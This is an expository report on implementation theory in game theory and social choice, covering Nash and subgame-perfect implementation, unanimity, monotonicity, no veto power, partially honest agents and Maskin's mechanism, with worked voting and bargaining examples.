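# Full implementation of social choice rules: unanimity, dominance and the design of bargaining protocols

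## What it means to implement a social choice rule

Implementation theory, a part of game theory and social choice theory, studies how to design procedures for group decisions. A group has to settle on one outcome, such as a candidate for an office, a way of sharing the cost of a road, or a price for renovating a house. The best outcome depends on the members' preferences, which the designer of the procedure does not know. She can write the rules of a game, but the members play it in their own interest. For some goals, there is a game that leads the players to the right outcome whatever their preferences. Much of the theory consists of conditions, such as unanimity, monotonicity and no veto power, that distinguish these goals from those for which no such game exists.

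Leonid Hurwicz formalized the subject in papers from 1960 and 1972. In a paper that circulated from 1977, Eric Maskin found the first general conditions under which every equilibrium of a game, not just one, gives a good outcome. Hurwicz and Maskin shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Roger Myerson. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) is the prize committee's survey of the field.

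### The model

Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) set out the standard model in *Implementation Theory*. There are n agents and a set of possible outcomes. A *state*, written θ, specifies how every agent ranks the outcomes. A *social choice rule* F assigns each state θ a non-empty set F(θ), containing the outcomes that count as best for the group. A rule whose sets always have exactly one member is a *social choice function*. Majority rule is an example when there are two candidates and an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent. The weak Pareto rule, which excludes an outcome only if every agent strictly prefers the same alternative to it, usually admits several outcomes.

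A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages for each agent and an outcome function g, which assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In an election, the messages are ballots and g is the method of counting. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are bids and g determines who gets the object and at what price. The agents can also design the mechanism themselves. In *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Serrano (2003) gives the example of a home owner and a contractor who write their own renovation contract, which a court then enforces.

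The agents know the state, and therefore everyone's ranking, and each knows that the others know it. Economists call this *complete information*. The designer knows only which states are possible, so g cannot depend on θ, and preferences can affect the outcome only through the messages. Complete information suits small groups whose members deal closely with each other. A home owner and a contractor, for example, both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, though neither could prove it in court. The assumption is far-fetched for a national electorate. The rest of this report assumes complete information unless private information is explicitly mentioned.

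A mechanism and a state together make a game. Predicting its outcome requires a theory of how people play, called a *solution concept*. The benchmark is *Nash equilibrium*, a list of messages, one per agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only her own message.

Nash equilibrium can also be defined in terms of sets. Given a combination of messages m, agent i's *attainable set* contains the outcomes she can bring about by varying her message while everyone else's stays fixed. Her *lower contour set* at g(m) in state θ contains all the outcomes she likes no better than g(m) in that state. The messages m are a Nash equilibrium in θ exactly when every agent's attainable set lies inside her lower contour set at g(m). Much of the difficulty in this subject starts with agents whose messages make no difference. Such an agent's attainable set contains only g(m), so she meets the condition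 however much she dislikes the outcome.

### Full, weak and partial implementation

Let NE(θ) be the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes of the mechanism in state θ. The mechanism *fully implements* F when NE(θ) = F(θ) in every state θ. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, split this condition into two requirements. Existence means that every outcome in F(θ) is the outcome of some equilibrium. Uniqueness means that every equilibrium leads to an outcome in F(θ). The name "uniqueness" is a little misleading, since a mechanism can satisfy this requirement with many equilibria. The same definition applies to any other solution concept, with its equilibria in place of Nash equilibria.

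*Weak implementation* keeps uniqueness and adds only that NE(θ) must not be empty. *Partial implementation* requires only that at least one equilibrium outcome lie in F(θ). Suppose F(θ) = {a, b}. A mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly a and b meets the full standard in that state. If all its equilibria lead to a, it meets the weak standard but not the full one. If some lead to a and others to a third outcome c, it meets only the partial standard. Writers differ on the labels, and Savva and colleagues use "partial" for the weak notion.

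Weak implementation is close to full implementation. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a mechanism that weakly implements F also fully implements a smaller rule, made up of only the outcomes that arise in equilibrium. For a social choice function, the two notions coincide. Going from partial to weak implementation is the hard part, because it requires eliminating equilibria with outcomes outside F.

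### Three voters who all prefer x

Three people choose between x and y by majority vote, and nobody may abstain. In state θ all three prefer x, so majority rule gives F(θ) = {x}. Suppose everyone nevertheless votes y, so y wins 3–0.

If voter 1 alone switches to x, the count becomes 2–1 and y still wins. Her attainable set is therefore {y}, and she gains nothing by switching. The same is true of voters 2 and 3, so "everyone votes y" is a Nash equilibrium, and it produces the outcome that all three like least.

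There are eight possible combinations of ballots, which fall into four kinds:

| Ballots | Winner | Can a voter gain by switching? | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote x | x | No, everyone already has her favourite | Yes |
| Two vote x, one votes y | x | No, everyone already has her favourite | Yes |
| One votes x, two vote y | y | Yes, either y voter can switch and make x win | No |
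| All vote y | y | No, a single switch leaves y ahead 2–1 | Yes |

Five of the eight combinations are equilibria, and one of the five is bad. The sincere ballot is an equilibrium in every state, so this mechanism partially implements majority rule. It does not weakly or fully implement it. Nor is the bad equilibrium a quirk of the state in which all three agree. As Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, observe, "everyone votes y" is an equilibrium whatever the voters' preferences, since no one voter can ever overturn it. (A vote for y by someone who prefers x is weakly dominated: a vote for x never does worse and sometimes does better. What a designer gains by assuming that people avoid such votes is a question for later.)

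Majority rule is a map from states to outcomes, so although the simple count of ballots fails to implement it, another mechanism may have equilibria that match it. With three or more voters, majority rule satisfies monotonicity and no veto power. Maskin proved that these two conditions are together sufficient for full implementation in Nash equilibrium, so at least one such mechanism exists.

Finding an attractive mechanism takes some ingenuity. Kirneva and Nuñez cite a 2021 theorem by Xiong on simultaneous voting mechanisms, in which people just vote and extra support never hurts an option. With two options, such a mechanism can implement only dictatorial rules. Their own mechanism gets round the theorem by adding a second question to the ballot. With three voters, each voter names an option and nominates one of the other two voters. A *bloc* is a majority who vote for the same option and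 nominate only members of that group. If there is a bloc, its option wins. Otherwise, a lottery gives each voter's option a chance equal to her share of the nominations.

In the earlier example, three voters prefer x but all vote y. If voter 1 nominates 2, voter 2 nominates 3, and voter 3 nominates 1, they form a bloc and y wins. If voter 1 then switches to x, voters 2 and 3 are not a bloc on their own, because voter 3 nominated voter 1, and the lottery decides. Each voter holds one of the three nominations, so x now wins with probability 1/3. Because voter 1 gains by switching, the unanimous vote for y is no longer an equilibrium. The same happens under other patterns of nomination, since some voter can always break the bloc and keep at least a third of the weight. When all three vote x, nobody gains by switching. Kirneva and Nuñez prove that for any odd number of voters the majority's option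 wins in every equilibrium of this game.

### The revelation principle and what it leaves open

The designer has a vast number of mechanisms to search, because a mechanism's messages can be anything. The revelation principle narrows the search using *direct mechanisms*, in which each agent simply reports her private information, or *type*. According to the principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

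The proof, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sketches, starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t). A new mechanism asks each agent for her type and treats a report of t′ exactly as the old one treated the message m(t′). If the others report honestly, an agent of type t who reports t′ gets what she would have got by sending m(t′) in the old equilibrium. Since m(t) was a best reply there, m(t′) was no better for her. Honesty is therefore a best reply in the new mechanism, and when everyone is honest the outcome is the same as in the old equilibrium.

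The argument shows that one equilibrium of the old game carries over to the new one, but it does not limit the new game's other equilibria. The principle therefore settles the question of partial implementation, because if honest reporting in a direct mechanism cannot reach a goal, no equilibrium of any mechanism can. It does not settle full implementation. Moving to a direct mechanism can even create bad equilibria, since the original mechanism may have included extra messages that served only to eliminate them.

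In an example from *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026), two agents each have a private type, 0 or 1, with equal odds, and each reports 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria, and the designer is better off with the truth. If the designer adds a third message, C, with payoffs such that C beats every lie and, once nobody lies, the truth beats C, only the honest equilibrium survives. No direct mechanism can do this, because an agent with two types has only two reports, and honest play uses both.

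Whitmeyer uses constructions of this kind to prove that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer judges each mechanism by her favourite equilibrium. Payments can overcome this limit in some settings. If types are independent, each agent's payoff depends only on her own type, and payments are unlimited and enter payoffs additively, then a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful can come as close as the designer likes to the payoff of any equilibrium of any mechanism.

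Complete information widens the gap between partial and full implementation further. Suppose three or more agents each report the whole state, including everyone's preferences. If all of them, or all but one, report the same state θ′, the outcome is f(θ′), where f is the social choice function the designer wants to implement. Otherwise the outcome is some fixed alternative. When everyone reports the true state, no agent can change the outcome alone, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium, just as with the three votes for y. For the same reason, when the true state is θ, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to report any false state θ″, and the outcome is then f(θ″).

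Maskin and Sjostrom use this scheme to illustrate the problem of multiple equilibria. The argument did not depend on f, so the same scheme partially implements every social choice function, including one that gives the group its least favourite outcome in every state. With three or more fully informed agents, then, partial implementation in Nash equilibrium does not restrict the designer's goals, and the only interesting problem is excluding the bad equilibria. Private information changes this, because an agent who alone knows her preferences must have a reason to reveal them. This requirement, *incentive compatibility*, rules out many goals even under partial implementation.

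### Why every equilibrium should have to be good

A designer who settles for partial implementation relies on people playing the equilibrium she wants, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes several cases that give her some reason to worry. In 1979 Robert Wilson studied auctions in which every winner of a share of a good pays the same price per unit. He found equilibria in which the bidders divide the good among themselves at a very low price, because each bids aggressively for anything up to her expected share and so deters the others from seeking more than theirs. Paul Klemperer later argued that this kind of implicit collusion had plagued real auctions, including the British electricity market. The double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, has infinitely many equilibria, whose gains from trade range from the most that private information allows down to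 zero. In an election with many candidates, if voters all believe that one candidate cannot win, they see a vote for her as wasted, and so she loses.

The reply is that honest reporting is the obvious thing to do, and an obvious equilibrium can serve as a *focal point*, one that each player expects the others to settle on. Serrano counts this in favour of the theory's mechanisms and adds that truthful equilibria are easy to learn, citing experiments by Chen. Kirneva and Nuñez likewise call the sincere equilibrium of a majority vote focal, and report a widely held belief that bad equilibria rarely occur, since some members of the majority would have to vote for the option they like less. This seems right for the three voters, since it is hard to imagine them all voting for y when they all want x and know that they all do.

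But the three voters are an easy case, because sincere voting gives each of them her favourite outcome. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) tested a harder case in the laboratory. Two workers, each a beginner or an expert and each knowing only their own skill, reported that skill, and the reports determined their tasks and pay. Honesty was a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report was better, whatever the other worker did. But for a beginner, falsely claiming expertise was just as good, and the pair did better if beginners always did it. When the options had neutral labels, both workers chose the "expert" option in 60.8% of cases. Both reported truthfully in 28.3%, and almost all of those were pairs of real experts.

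The experimenters then changed the wording but not the payoffs, so that workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The truthful equilibrium became 36 percentage points more common, and the share of beginners who told the truth rose from 20% to 65%. So the obviousness of truth does affect what people report, at least when a misreport is plainly a lie, though about a third of the beginners still lied.

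Relying on players to be honest therefore seems reasonable when they like the honest equilibrium best, and risky when they all prefer some other equilibrium. A designer who does not know their preferences often cannot tell which case she faces. That is a better reason to require that every equilibrium be good than examples like the one in which three friends vote for y against their own preferences.

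## Unanimity and its stronger and weaker relatives

When three voters all prefer x to y, hardly anyone would dispute that the group should choose x over y. Several conditions on social choice rules cover cases like this one, in which the agents agree completely or almost completely. Unanimity is one of these conditions. Although it looks weak, every rule that a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium satisfies a version of it, and when agents dislike lying when it gains them nothing, unanimity alone is sufficient for full implementation.

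### Definitions

An outcome is *top* for an agent if she likes it at least as well as every other outcome. She may have several top outcomes if she is indifferent between them. Maskin and Sjostrom define the following conditions for a rule F with n agents, each applying to every state θ.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | If a is top for every agent, F(θ) contains a |
| Strong unanimity | If every agent strictly prefers a to everything else, F(θ) = {a} |
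| No veto power | If a is top for at least n − 1 agents, F(θ) contains a |
| Weak Pareto optimality | F(θ) contains no outcome if another is strictly better for everyone |
| Pareto optimality | F(θ) contains no outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone |
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between a and b, and F(θ) contains b, it also contains a |

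Unanimity and no veto power only require F(θ) to include certain outcomes, whereas the two Pareto optimality conditions exclude outcomes from it. Even a useless rule that picks every outcome in every state therefore satisfies unanimity and no veto power, but it fails strong unanimity.

Suppose for now that nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes, so the two versions of Pareto optimality coincide. If everyone's favourite is a, any other outcome is worse for everybody, so a Pareto optimal rule must pick a alone. Pareto optimality thus implies strong unanimity, which implies unanimity. No veto power also implies unanimity, since an outcome that is top for all n agents is top for at least n − 1 of them.

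Pareto optimality does not imply no veto power. The Borda rule, which awards points by rank and picks the outcome with the most, shows why. With four outcomes, first place earns four points and last place one:

| Points | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b |
| 3 | c | a |
| 2 | d | c |
| 1 | b | d |

Two of the three agents rank b first, so the no-veto-power condition requires the rule to pick b. But b earns 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 points and a earns 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the Borda rule picks a. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the Borda rule can violate the condition whenever there are more outcomes than agents.

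### What ties change

In the next state, agents 2 and 3 are indifferent between a and b:

| | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | b | a and b |
| Next | a | c |
| Worst | c | |

Here b is a top choice for all three agents, so unanimity requires the rule to pick b. Since a is also a top choice for two of them, no veto power requires the rule to pick a as well. Weak Pareto optimality allows this, because b is not strictly better for agents 2 and 3, but full Pareto optimality forbids it. When such states are possible, no Pareto optimal rule satisfies no veto power, though the weak Pareto rule always does.

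A rule that picked only a in this state would be weakly Pareto optimal and would still break unanimity. The well-known egalitarian bargaining solution, which divides gains so that everyone's utility is equal, behaves this way. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018), in *Partially-honest Nash implementation*, consider three people for whom the best agreement yields utilities of 1, 1 and 2. All three rank this agreement top, but the egalitarian solution picks utilities of 1, 1 and 1, which leaves the third person worse off and benefits nobody.

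Full Pareto optimality rules out this kind of waste, but it does not imply unanimity when there are ties. If two outcomes are both top for everyone, a Pareto optimal rule may pick just one of them, while unanimity requires both. A social choice function picks only one outcome, so it cannot be unanimous if such a state can occur. A Pareto optimal rule that also satisfies Pareto indifference is unanimous. If a is top for everyone and the rule picks b, then everyone likes a at least as well as b, and by Pareto optimality nobody strictly prefers a. Everyone is therefore indifferent between them, so the rule must also pick a.

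### The unanimity procedure

The unanimity condition has little to do with what people ordinarily call deciding by unanimity, a procedure in which a group does nothing unless everyone consents. In one such procedure, each agent names an outcome. If they all name the same one, it is implemented, and otherwise the status quo a₀ stays in place.

In this mechanism, when everyone names a, each agent can bring about only a or a₀, so naming a is an equilibrium exactly when every agent likes a at least as well as a₀. Any disagreement leads to a₀, and everyone naming a₀ is always an equilibrium. The mechanism therefore fully implements the rule that picks all outcomes that nobody likes less than a₀, which Maskin and Sjostrom call the *individually rational* correspondence.

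This rule satisfies unanimity, because an outcome that is top for everyone is never worse than a₀ for anyone. It violates the no-veto-power condition, since one agent who prefers a₀ can block an outcome that all the others rank top. It also violates strong unanimity, because it always includes a₀, even when everyone would rather have something else. A dictatorship, which picks all of one person's top outcomes, also satisfies unanimity, although it ignores everyone else's preferences.

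The example also proves that a rule can be fully implemented without satisfying no veto power. A less obvious case appears in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024), which studies ways of merging people's probability estimates into one. In a parimutuel betting market, where the winners share the pool, the prices amount to such a merged estimate. These prices are Nash equilibrium outcomes under particular assumptions, including logarithmic utility. No veto power would require the price to be p whenever everyone except one person puts the probability of an event at p, but the price can differ from p.

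### Why Nash implementation requires unanimity

Suppose a mechanism fully implements F and some combination of messages m produces outcome a. In any state where every agent ranks a at the top, no agent can do better by changing her message, so m is a Nash equilibrium. Since all equilibrium outcomes must belong to F, F must pick a in that state.

The proof assumes that the mechanism can produce a, which must be true if F picks a in some state. If F never picks a, the designer can leave it out, and then F may ignore it even when everyone ranks it top. In the extreme case, F picks the same outcome in every state, and a mechanism with only that outcome implements it. Full implementation therefore requires unanimity relative to the set of outcomes that the mechanism can produce. This is part (iii) of Moore and Repullo's 1990 necessary and sufficient condition for Nash implementation.

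Sjostrom gave a procedure in 1991 for finding that set. Maskin and Sjostrom call an outcome *problematic* if everyone ranks it top in some state where F does not pick it. Any mechanism that could produce it would have a bad equilibrium, so the designer has to remove it. Removing one outcome can make another problematic. Suppose that in some state everyone ranks c above b and b above a, but F picks only a. The designer must remove c, which leaves b as everyone's favourite, so the designer must remove b as well. If F picks b in some other state, the designer cannot remove it, and no mechanism Nash implements F.

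Unanimity also helps to prove that a mechanism works. Many such proofs use an *integer game*, in which each agent names an outcome and a whole number, and whoever names the highest number gets her outcome. If every agent can enter the game and win it, any equilibrium outcome must be top-ranked for everyone, and unanimity ensures that F picks it. If one agent cannot enter, the outcome need only be top-ranked for the other n − 1. Proofs then use the no-veto-power condition, or some weaker substitute, to ensure that F picks it.

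### Mechanisms with several stages

When a mechanism has several stages, the usual solution concept is *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium from every stage onward, including stages that the players never reach. In 1990 Abreu and Sen found a condition, α, that is necessary for full implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium and, together with no veto power, sufficient when there are three or more agents. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient in that case, by replacing no veto power with unanimity and a small addition to α.

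Unanimity is necessary for the same reason as before. If a is top for everyone among the outcomes that the mechanism can produce, nobody has a reason to leave a path to a, whatever equilibrium would follow if she did. Condition α is like monotonicity, which in Nash implementation requires that when an outcome drops out of F, someone has changed her ranking of that outcome against another. With several stages, the change can concern two other outcomes, provided that a chain of moves connects them to the one that dropped out.

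One of Vartiainen's examples uses the Borda rule with five outcomes. Agents 1 and 2 rank them a, b, c, d, e in both of two states, θ and φ. Agent 3 ranks them e, c, b, a, d in θ and b, c, e, a, d in φ. The Borda rule picks a in θ, with 12 points against 11 for b, and b in φ, with 13 against 12 for a. No agent's ranking of a against any other outcome changes between the states, since agent 3 prefers a only to d in both. The rule therefore violates monotonicity, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium. It also violates the no-veto-power condition, since agents 1 and 2 both rank a first in φ but the rule picks b.

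A game with stages can distinguish the two states. The game starts at a, and agent 3 may move to d, then agent 1 to e, then agent 3 to b. In θ, each agent would rather stay than take the next step. In φ, agent 3 prefers b to e and would take the last step. Vartiainen's mechanism attaches an integer game to each stage, arranged so that in φ agent 3 can secure her favourite, b, by taking the first step. Claiming θ when the state is φ is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

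Condition α requires such a chain whenever F picks a in θ but not in φ. In θ, each agent in the chain must like the current outcome at least as well as the next one. In φ, the last agent must strictly prefer the next outcome, and no agent in the chain may rank her current outcome top. A further clause matters only with ties. Monotonicity roughly corresponds to a chain with a single step. Vartiainen's addition covers cases in which only one agent could object to a in φ. If the best outcome that she can reach alone is top for everyone else, then F must pick it. With strict preferences the addition is redundant, and α and unanimity together are necessary and sufficient. If F also picks every outcome in some state, α already implies unanimity. As in Nash implementation, unanimity is a separate requirement only for outcomes that the mechanism can produce but F never picks.

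### Agents who would rather not lie

In the reporting scheme described earlier, an agent who alone abandons a shared lie neither gains nor loses. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call an agent *partially honest* if she would lie to get a better outcome but strictly prefers the truth whenever it leaves her at least as well off. They prove that in a group of three or more, one such agent is enough for the designer to implement any rule that satisfies no veto power, even if the rule is not monotonic.

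In their mechanism, each agent announces a state, an outcome and a positive integer. If at least n − 1 agents announce the same state and the same outcome a, and F picks a in that state, the result is a. Otherwise, the result is the outcome announced by the agent with the highest integer.

If everyone announces the true state and the same outcome from F, nobody can change the result and nobody is lying, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone announces the same false state, a partially honest agent will switch to the true one, because the outcome stays the same and she prefers to tell the truth, so this is not an equilibrium. In every other case, at least n − 1 agents can enter the integer game and win it, so an equilibrium outcome must be the top choice of all of them, and F selects it by no veto power.

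The argument needs the no-veto-power condition to handle the case where n − 1 agents announce a false state and one honest agent announces the true one. The honest agent cannot change the outcome. The others could enter the integer game, but they have no reason to if the outcome is already their top choice.

If all the agents are partially honest, this cannot happen. Any of the n − 1 liars could instead announce the true state, along with the same outcome and the highest integer, and get the same result without lying, which a partially honest agent prefers. In every remaining equilibrium, either n − 1 agents have announced the true state, or everyone can enter the integer game and so already has a top outcome. In the second case, unanimity guarantees that the rule selects the outcome. Lombardi and Yoshihara prove the general result that with three or more agents, all partially honest, a designer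 can implement every unanimous rule.

They also find the exact condition under which a unanimous rule can be implemented when the designer knows only that at least one agent is honest. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains, satisfies this condition with three or more agents, though it violates both monotonicity and no veto power. The condition fails for the *core*, which consists of the outcomes that no subgroup could replace with one that is better for some of its members and worse for none. In their counterexample, two of three agents are indifferent between all the outcomes in the true state, while the third strictly prefers y, the only outcome in the core. If only the third agent is honest, the other two can insist on a false state without making themselves worse off, whereas they would tell the truth if they were honest too.

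Dutta and Sen show that integer games, an odd feature of these mechanisms, are sometimes unnecessary when agents are honest. Suppose the group is dividing goods, everyone is partially honest, and the designer can leave any agents she chooses with nothing. Each agent reports the state. If all the reports agree, the designer carries out the division her social choice function prescribes for that state. If all but one agree, the dissenter gets the share she would have got by agreeing, and the others get nothing. With more disagreement, everyone gets nothing. An agent's report then never affects her own share, so a partially honest agent strictly prefers the truth whatever the others do. Without this preference for honesty, the mechanism fails, because three different false reports are also an equilibrium, in which everyone gets nothing.

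Honesty helps less when there are only two agents. If they report different states, the designer cannot tell which one is lying, so she needs an outcome that rewards neither. Suppose one agent ranks a first and b last, the other ranks b first and a last, and F picks both a and b. The designer then needs an outcome that the first agent likes no better than b and the second likes no better than a. Only b meets the first requirement and only a meets the second, so she cannot implement F even if both agents are partially honest.

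### What the designer has to know

The designer has to know that honest agents exist, though not who they are, and Dutta and Sen weaken even this requirement. Suppose one particular agent is honest with some tiny probability and everyone else is purely self-interested. When the others agree on a lie, any one of them can deviate and name a very large number. If the possibly honest agent has joined in the lie, this changes nothing, but if she has told the truth, the deviator chooses the outcome. The lie can therefore be an equilibrium only if its outcome is already the top choice of n − 1 agents, so no veto power is again sufficient.

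The probability still cannot be zero, because any false consensus would then be an equilibrium again. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, beginners who had to type out their lies were honest at a rate of 65%. If each member of a group of three were independently honest at that rate, at least one would be honest about 96% of the time, but all three would be honest only about 27% of the time. At the 20% rate found with neutral labels, the chance of at least one honest member falls to 49%. The comparison is rough, since lying made the pairs in the experiment better off. Still, it suggests that Dutta and Sen's assumption is reasonable for a well-worded mechanism and that assuming everyone is honest is optimistic.

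What agents are honest about also matters. Dutta and Sen's agents dislike misreporting anyone's preferences. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017), in *Treading a fine line*, consider agents who care about telling the truth only about certain people, always including themselves. If for every person there is someone who does not mind lying about her, and any combination of individual preferences is possible, then monotonicity is again necessary, as Maskin found for agents with no preference for honesty. This happens, for example, if each agent reports her own preferences truthfully but does not mind lying about anyone else's, a kind of honesty that seems fairly common.

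## Nash equilibrium: monotonicity and no veto power

The standard theory of Nash implementation assumes that agents care only about the outcome and will lie whenever lying leaves them no worse off. Maskin proved that a designer can fully implement a rule with such agents only if the rule is monotonic. With three or more agents, monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient. Researchers have since narrowed the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions and tried to avoid the integer game in Maskin's proof.

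### Monotonicity

Let Lᵢ(a, θ) be agent i's lower contour set at a in state θ. A rule F is *monotonic* if, for every outcome a and all states θ and θ′, F picks a in θ′ whenever it picks a in θ and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i. The inclusion means that no outcome moves above a in any agent's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′.

The condition is often easier to use in reverse. If a monotonic rule F picks a in θ but not in θ′, then there is an agent and an outcome b such that the agent likes a at least as much as b in θ but strictly prefers b to a in θ′. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. A monotonic rule therefore cannot drop a merely because people change how they rank the other outcomes among themselves, or because a rises in their rankings.

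Full Nash implementation requires monotonicity. Suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and F picks a in θ. Then some combination of messages m is an equilibrium in θ and produces a, so each agent's attainable set at m lies inside Lᵢ(a, θ). If Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, each attainable set also lies inside Lᵢ(a, θ′). So m is still an equilibrium in θ′ and still produces a, and full implementation requires F to pick a in θ′. The argument holds for any number of agents and any kind of mechanism.

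### King Solomon's dispute

In the First Book of Kings, two women both claim to be the mother of a baby. Solomon orders his men to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give the baby to her rival, the other tells him to go ahead, and Solomon awards the baby to the woman who begged.

Serrano presents the case with four outcomes, following a 1989 paper by Glazer and Ma. Ann gets the baby (a), Beth gets him (b), Solomon has him cut in half (c), or everyone dies (d). Ann is the mother in state α, and Beth is the mother in state β.

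| | Ann in α | Beth in α | Ann in β | Beth in β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | a | b |
| Second | b | c | c | a |
| Third | c | a | b | c |
| Worst | d | d | d | d |

Solomon wants a in α and b in β. Ann ranks a first in both states, so her lower contour set at a does not change. Beth's is {a, d} in α and {a, c, d} in β. Neither set loses an outcome from α to β, so a monotonic rule that picks a in α must also pick it in β. Solomon's rule picks b in β, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium. The rule still fails monotonicity if d is removed, as in the three-outcome version in *Programming and Verifying Subgame Perfect Mechanisms*.

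Beth prefers b, where she gets the baby, to a, where her rival does, whether or not he is hers, so Solomon cannot use that preference to identify the mother. The real mother differs from the impostor because she would rather lose her son than see him killed. This makes her more willing to accept her rival getting him, so it gives her no reason to upset an equilibrium with that outcome.

As Serrano points out, Solomon got round this only by cheating. In effect, he announced that he would ask each woman who the mother was, give the baby to the woman they both named, and cut him in two if they disagreed. Suppose Ann is the mother. It is not an equilibrium for both to name Ann, since Beth would rather have the baby cut in two than given to Ann, and can bring this about by naming herself. If they disagree, whoever named Ann gains by switching, because both women would rather Beth got the baby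 than have him cut in two. The only equilibrium is for both to name Beth, which gives the baby to the impostor. By symmetry, the same happens when Beth is the mother. Solomon got the right answer only because he changed the rules once Ann had given way. If Beth had expected this, she would probably have given way too.

### Maskin's mechanism

Maskin stated his sufficiency theorem in 1977 without a complete proof, and Williams, Repullo and Saijo published rigorous proofs between 1986 and 1988. Maskin's own paper, *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, had circulated since 1977 but did not appear in a journal until 1999. The version below, which Serrano takes from Repullo, requires at least three agents. Each agent names an outcome, a state and a nonnegative integer.

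- **Consensus.** If everyone sends the same message (a, θ, 0), and F picks a in θ, the outcome is a.
- **One dissenter.** If all agents but one send such a message, and the remaining agent names some outcome b, she gets b as long as she likes it no better than a *in the state θ that the others announced*. Otherwise the outcome is a.
- **Integer game.** In every other case, the highest number wins, and ties go to the agent who comes first in some fixed order.

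The mechanism relies mainly on the clause about the dissenter. If the others report her preferences truthfully, she can get only outcomes she likes no better than the one they agreed on, so she gains from dissenting only if they have lied about her preferences.

The first half of the proof shows that every outcome F picks is an equilibrium outcome. Suppose the true state is θ and F picks a there. If everyone sends (a, θ, 0), a lone deviator can bring about only outcomes in her lower contour set at a, so nobody gains by deviating.

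For the other half, suppose the true state is θ and the agents agree in equilibrium on some a and a possibly false state θ″. If F does not select a in θ, then by monotonicity some agent weakly prefers a to some b in θ″ but strictly prefers b to a in θ. She can get b by dissenting and naming it, so the consensus is not an equilibrium.

If the equilibrium messages lead to the integer game, which anyone could win, the outcome must be a top choice for everyone, so F picks it by unanimity.

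The remaining case is a consensus with one dissenter. Any of the other n − 1 agents could trigger the integer game and win it by announcing a large enough number, so the outcome must be top for each of them. The dissenter can only choose from her lower contour set at a, and she may strongly dislike the outcome. The proof uses the no veto power condition here. Since n − 1 agents rank the outcome top, F must select it, which completes the proof.

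As with partially honest agents, the case of two agents is harder and needs further conditions.

In many economic settings, no veto power holds automatically. If there is a good such as money that everybody wants more of, no outcome is top for two agents, since each would rather have all the money. Monotonicity is then necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation when there are at least three agents. The competitive rule, which picks the allocations that could arise from trade at market prices, is monotonic, and so implementable, provided that everyone ends up with some of each good. When someone ends up with none of a good, monotonicity can fail, because the market equilibrium may depend on how she ranks bundles that the economy could never supply.

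### Why no veto power is more than the designer needs

The rule that picks every outcome nobody likes less than the status quo a₀ violates the no veto power condition, yet the unanimity procedure implements it. In *The Theory of Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, Maskin (1985) gave another example of a rule that violates the condition, with three voters who have strict preferences over a, b and c. The rule picks a if a majority prefers a to b, and b if a majority prefers b to a, except that it picks c if all three voters rank c first. This rule is monotonic and unanimous, but it violates no veto power because it does not pick c when only two voters rank c first.

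Maskin's mechanism fails to implement this rule. Suppose voter 1 ranks b over a over c in state θ, while voters 2 and 3 prefer a to b, so the rule picks a. In the true state θ′, voter 1 ranks b over c over a, and voters 2 and 3 rank c first. If voters 2 and 3 announce (a, θ, 0) and voter 1 dissents by naming c, she gets c, because she ranks it below a in θ. Voters 2 and 3 then have their favourite outcome. Voter 1 would prefer b, but she cannot get it, because she ranks b above a in θ. So c is an equilibrium outcome in θ′, although the rule does not pick it there.

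Maskin and Sjostrom call c an *awkward outcome* for voter 1. In general, c is awkward for an agent in her lower contour set at (a, θ) if, in some state, it is her best outcome in that set, everyone else ranks it top, and F does not pick it. The remedy is to change the clause about the dissenter so that she can never get an awkward outcome. In the example, voter 1 can then get only a. This does no harm, because the mechanism never relied on her to object to a. If the majority switches to b, some voter who preferred a to b must now prefer b, and she can still get it.

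The status quo rule has no awkward outcomes. If F picks a in θ, the agent's lower contour set at a includes a₀. If c is her best outcome in that set and everyone else ranks c top, then everyone likes c at least as well as a₀, so F picks c.

Let Cᵢ(a, θ) be agent i's lower contour set Lᵢ(a, θ) without its awkward outcomes. F is *strongly monotonic* if it satisfies monotonicity with Cᵢ(a, θ) in place of Lᵢ(a, θ), meaning that if F picks a at θ and Cᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, then F also picks a at θ′. Every Nash implementable rule is strongly monotonic. With three or more agents, strong monotonicity is also sufficient for Nash implementation if every strict ranking of the outcomes is possible.

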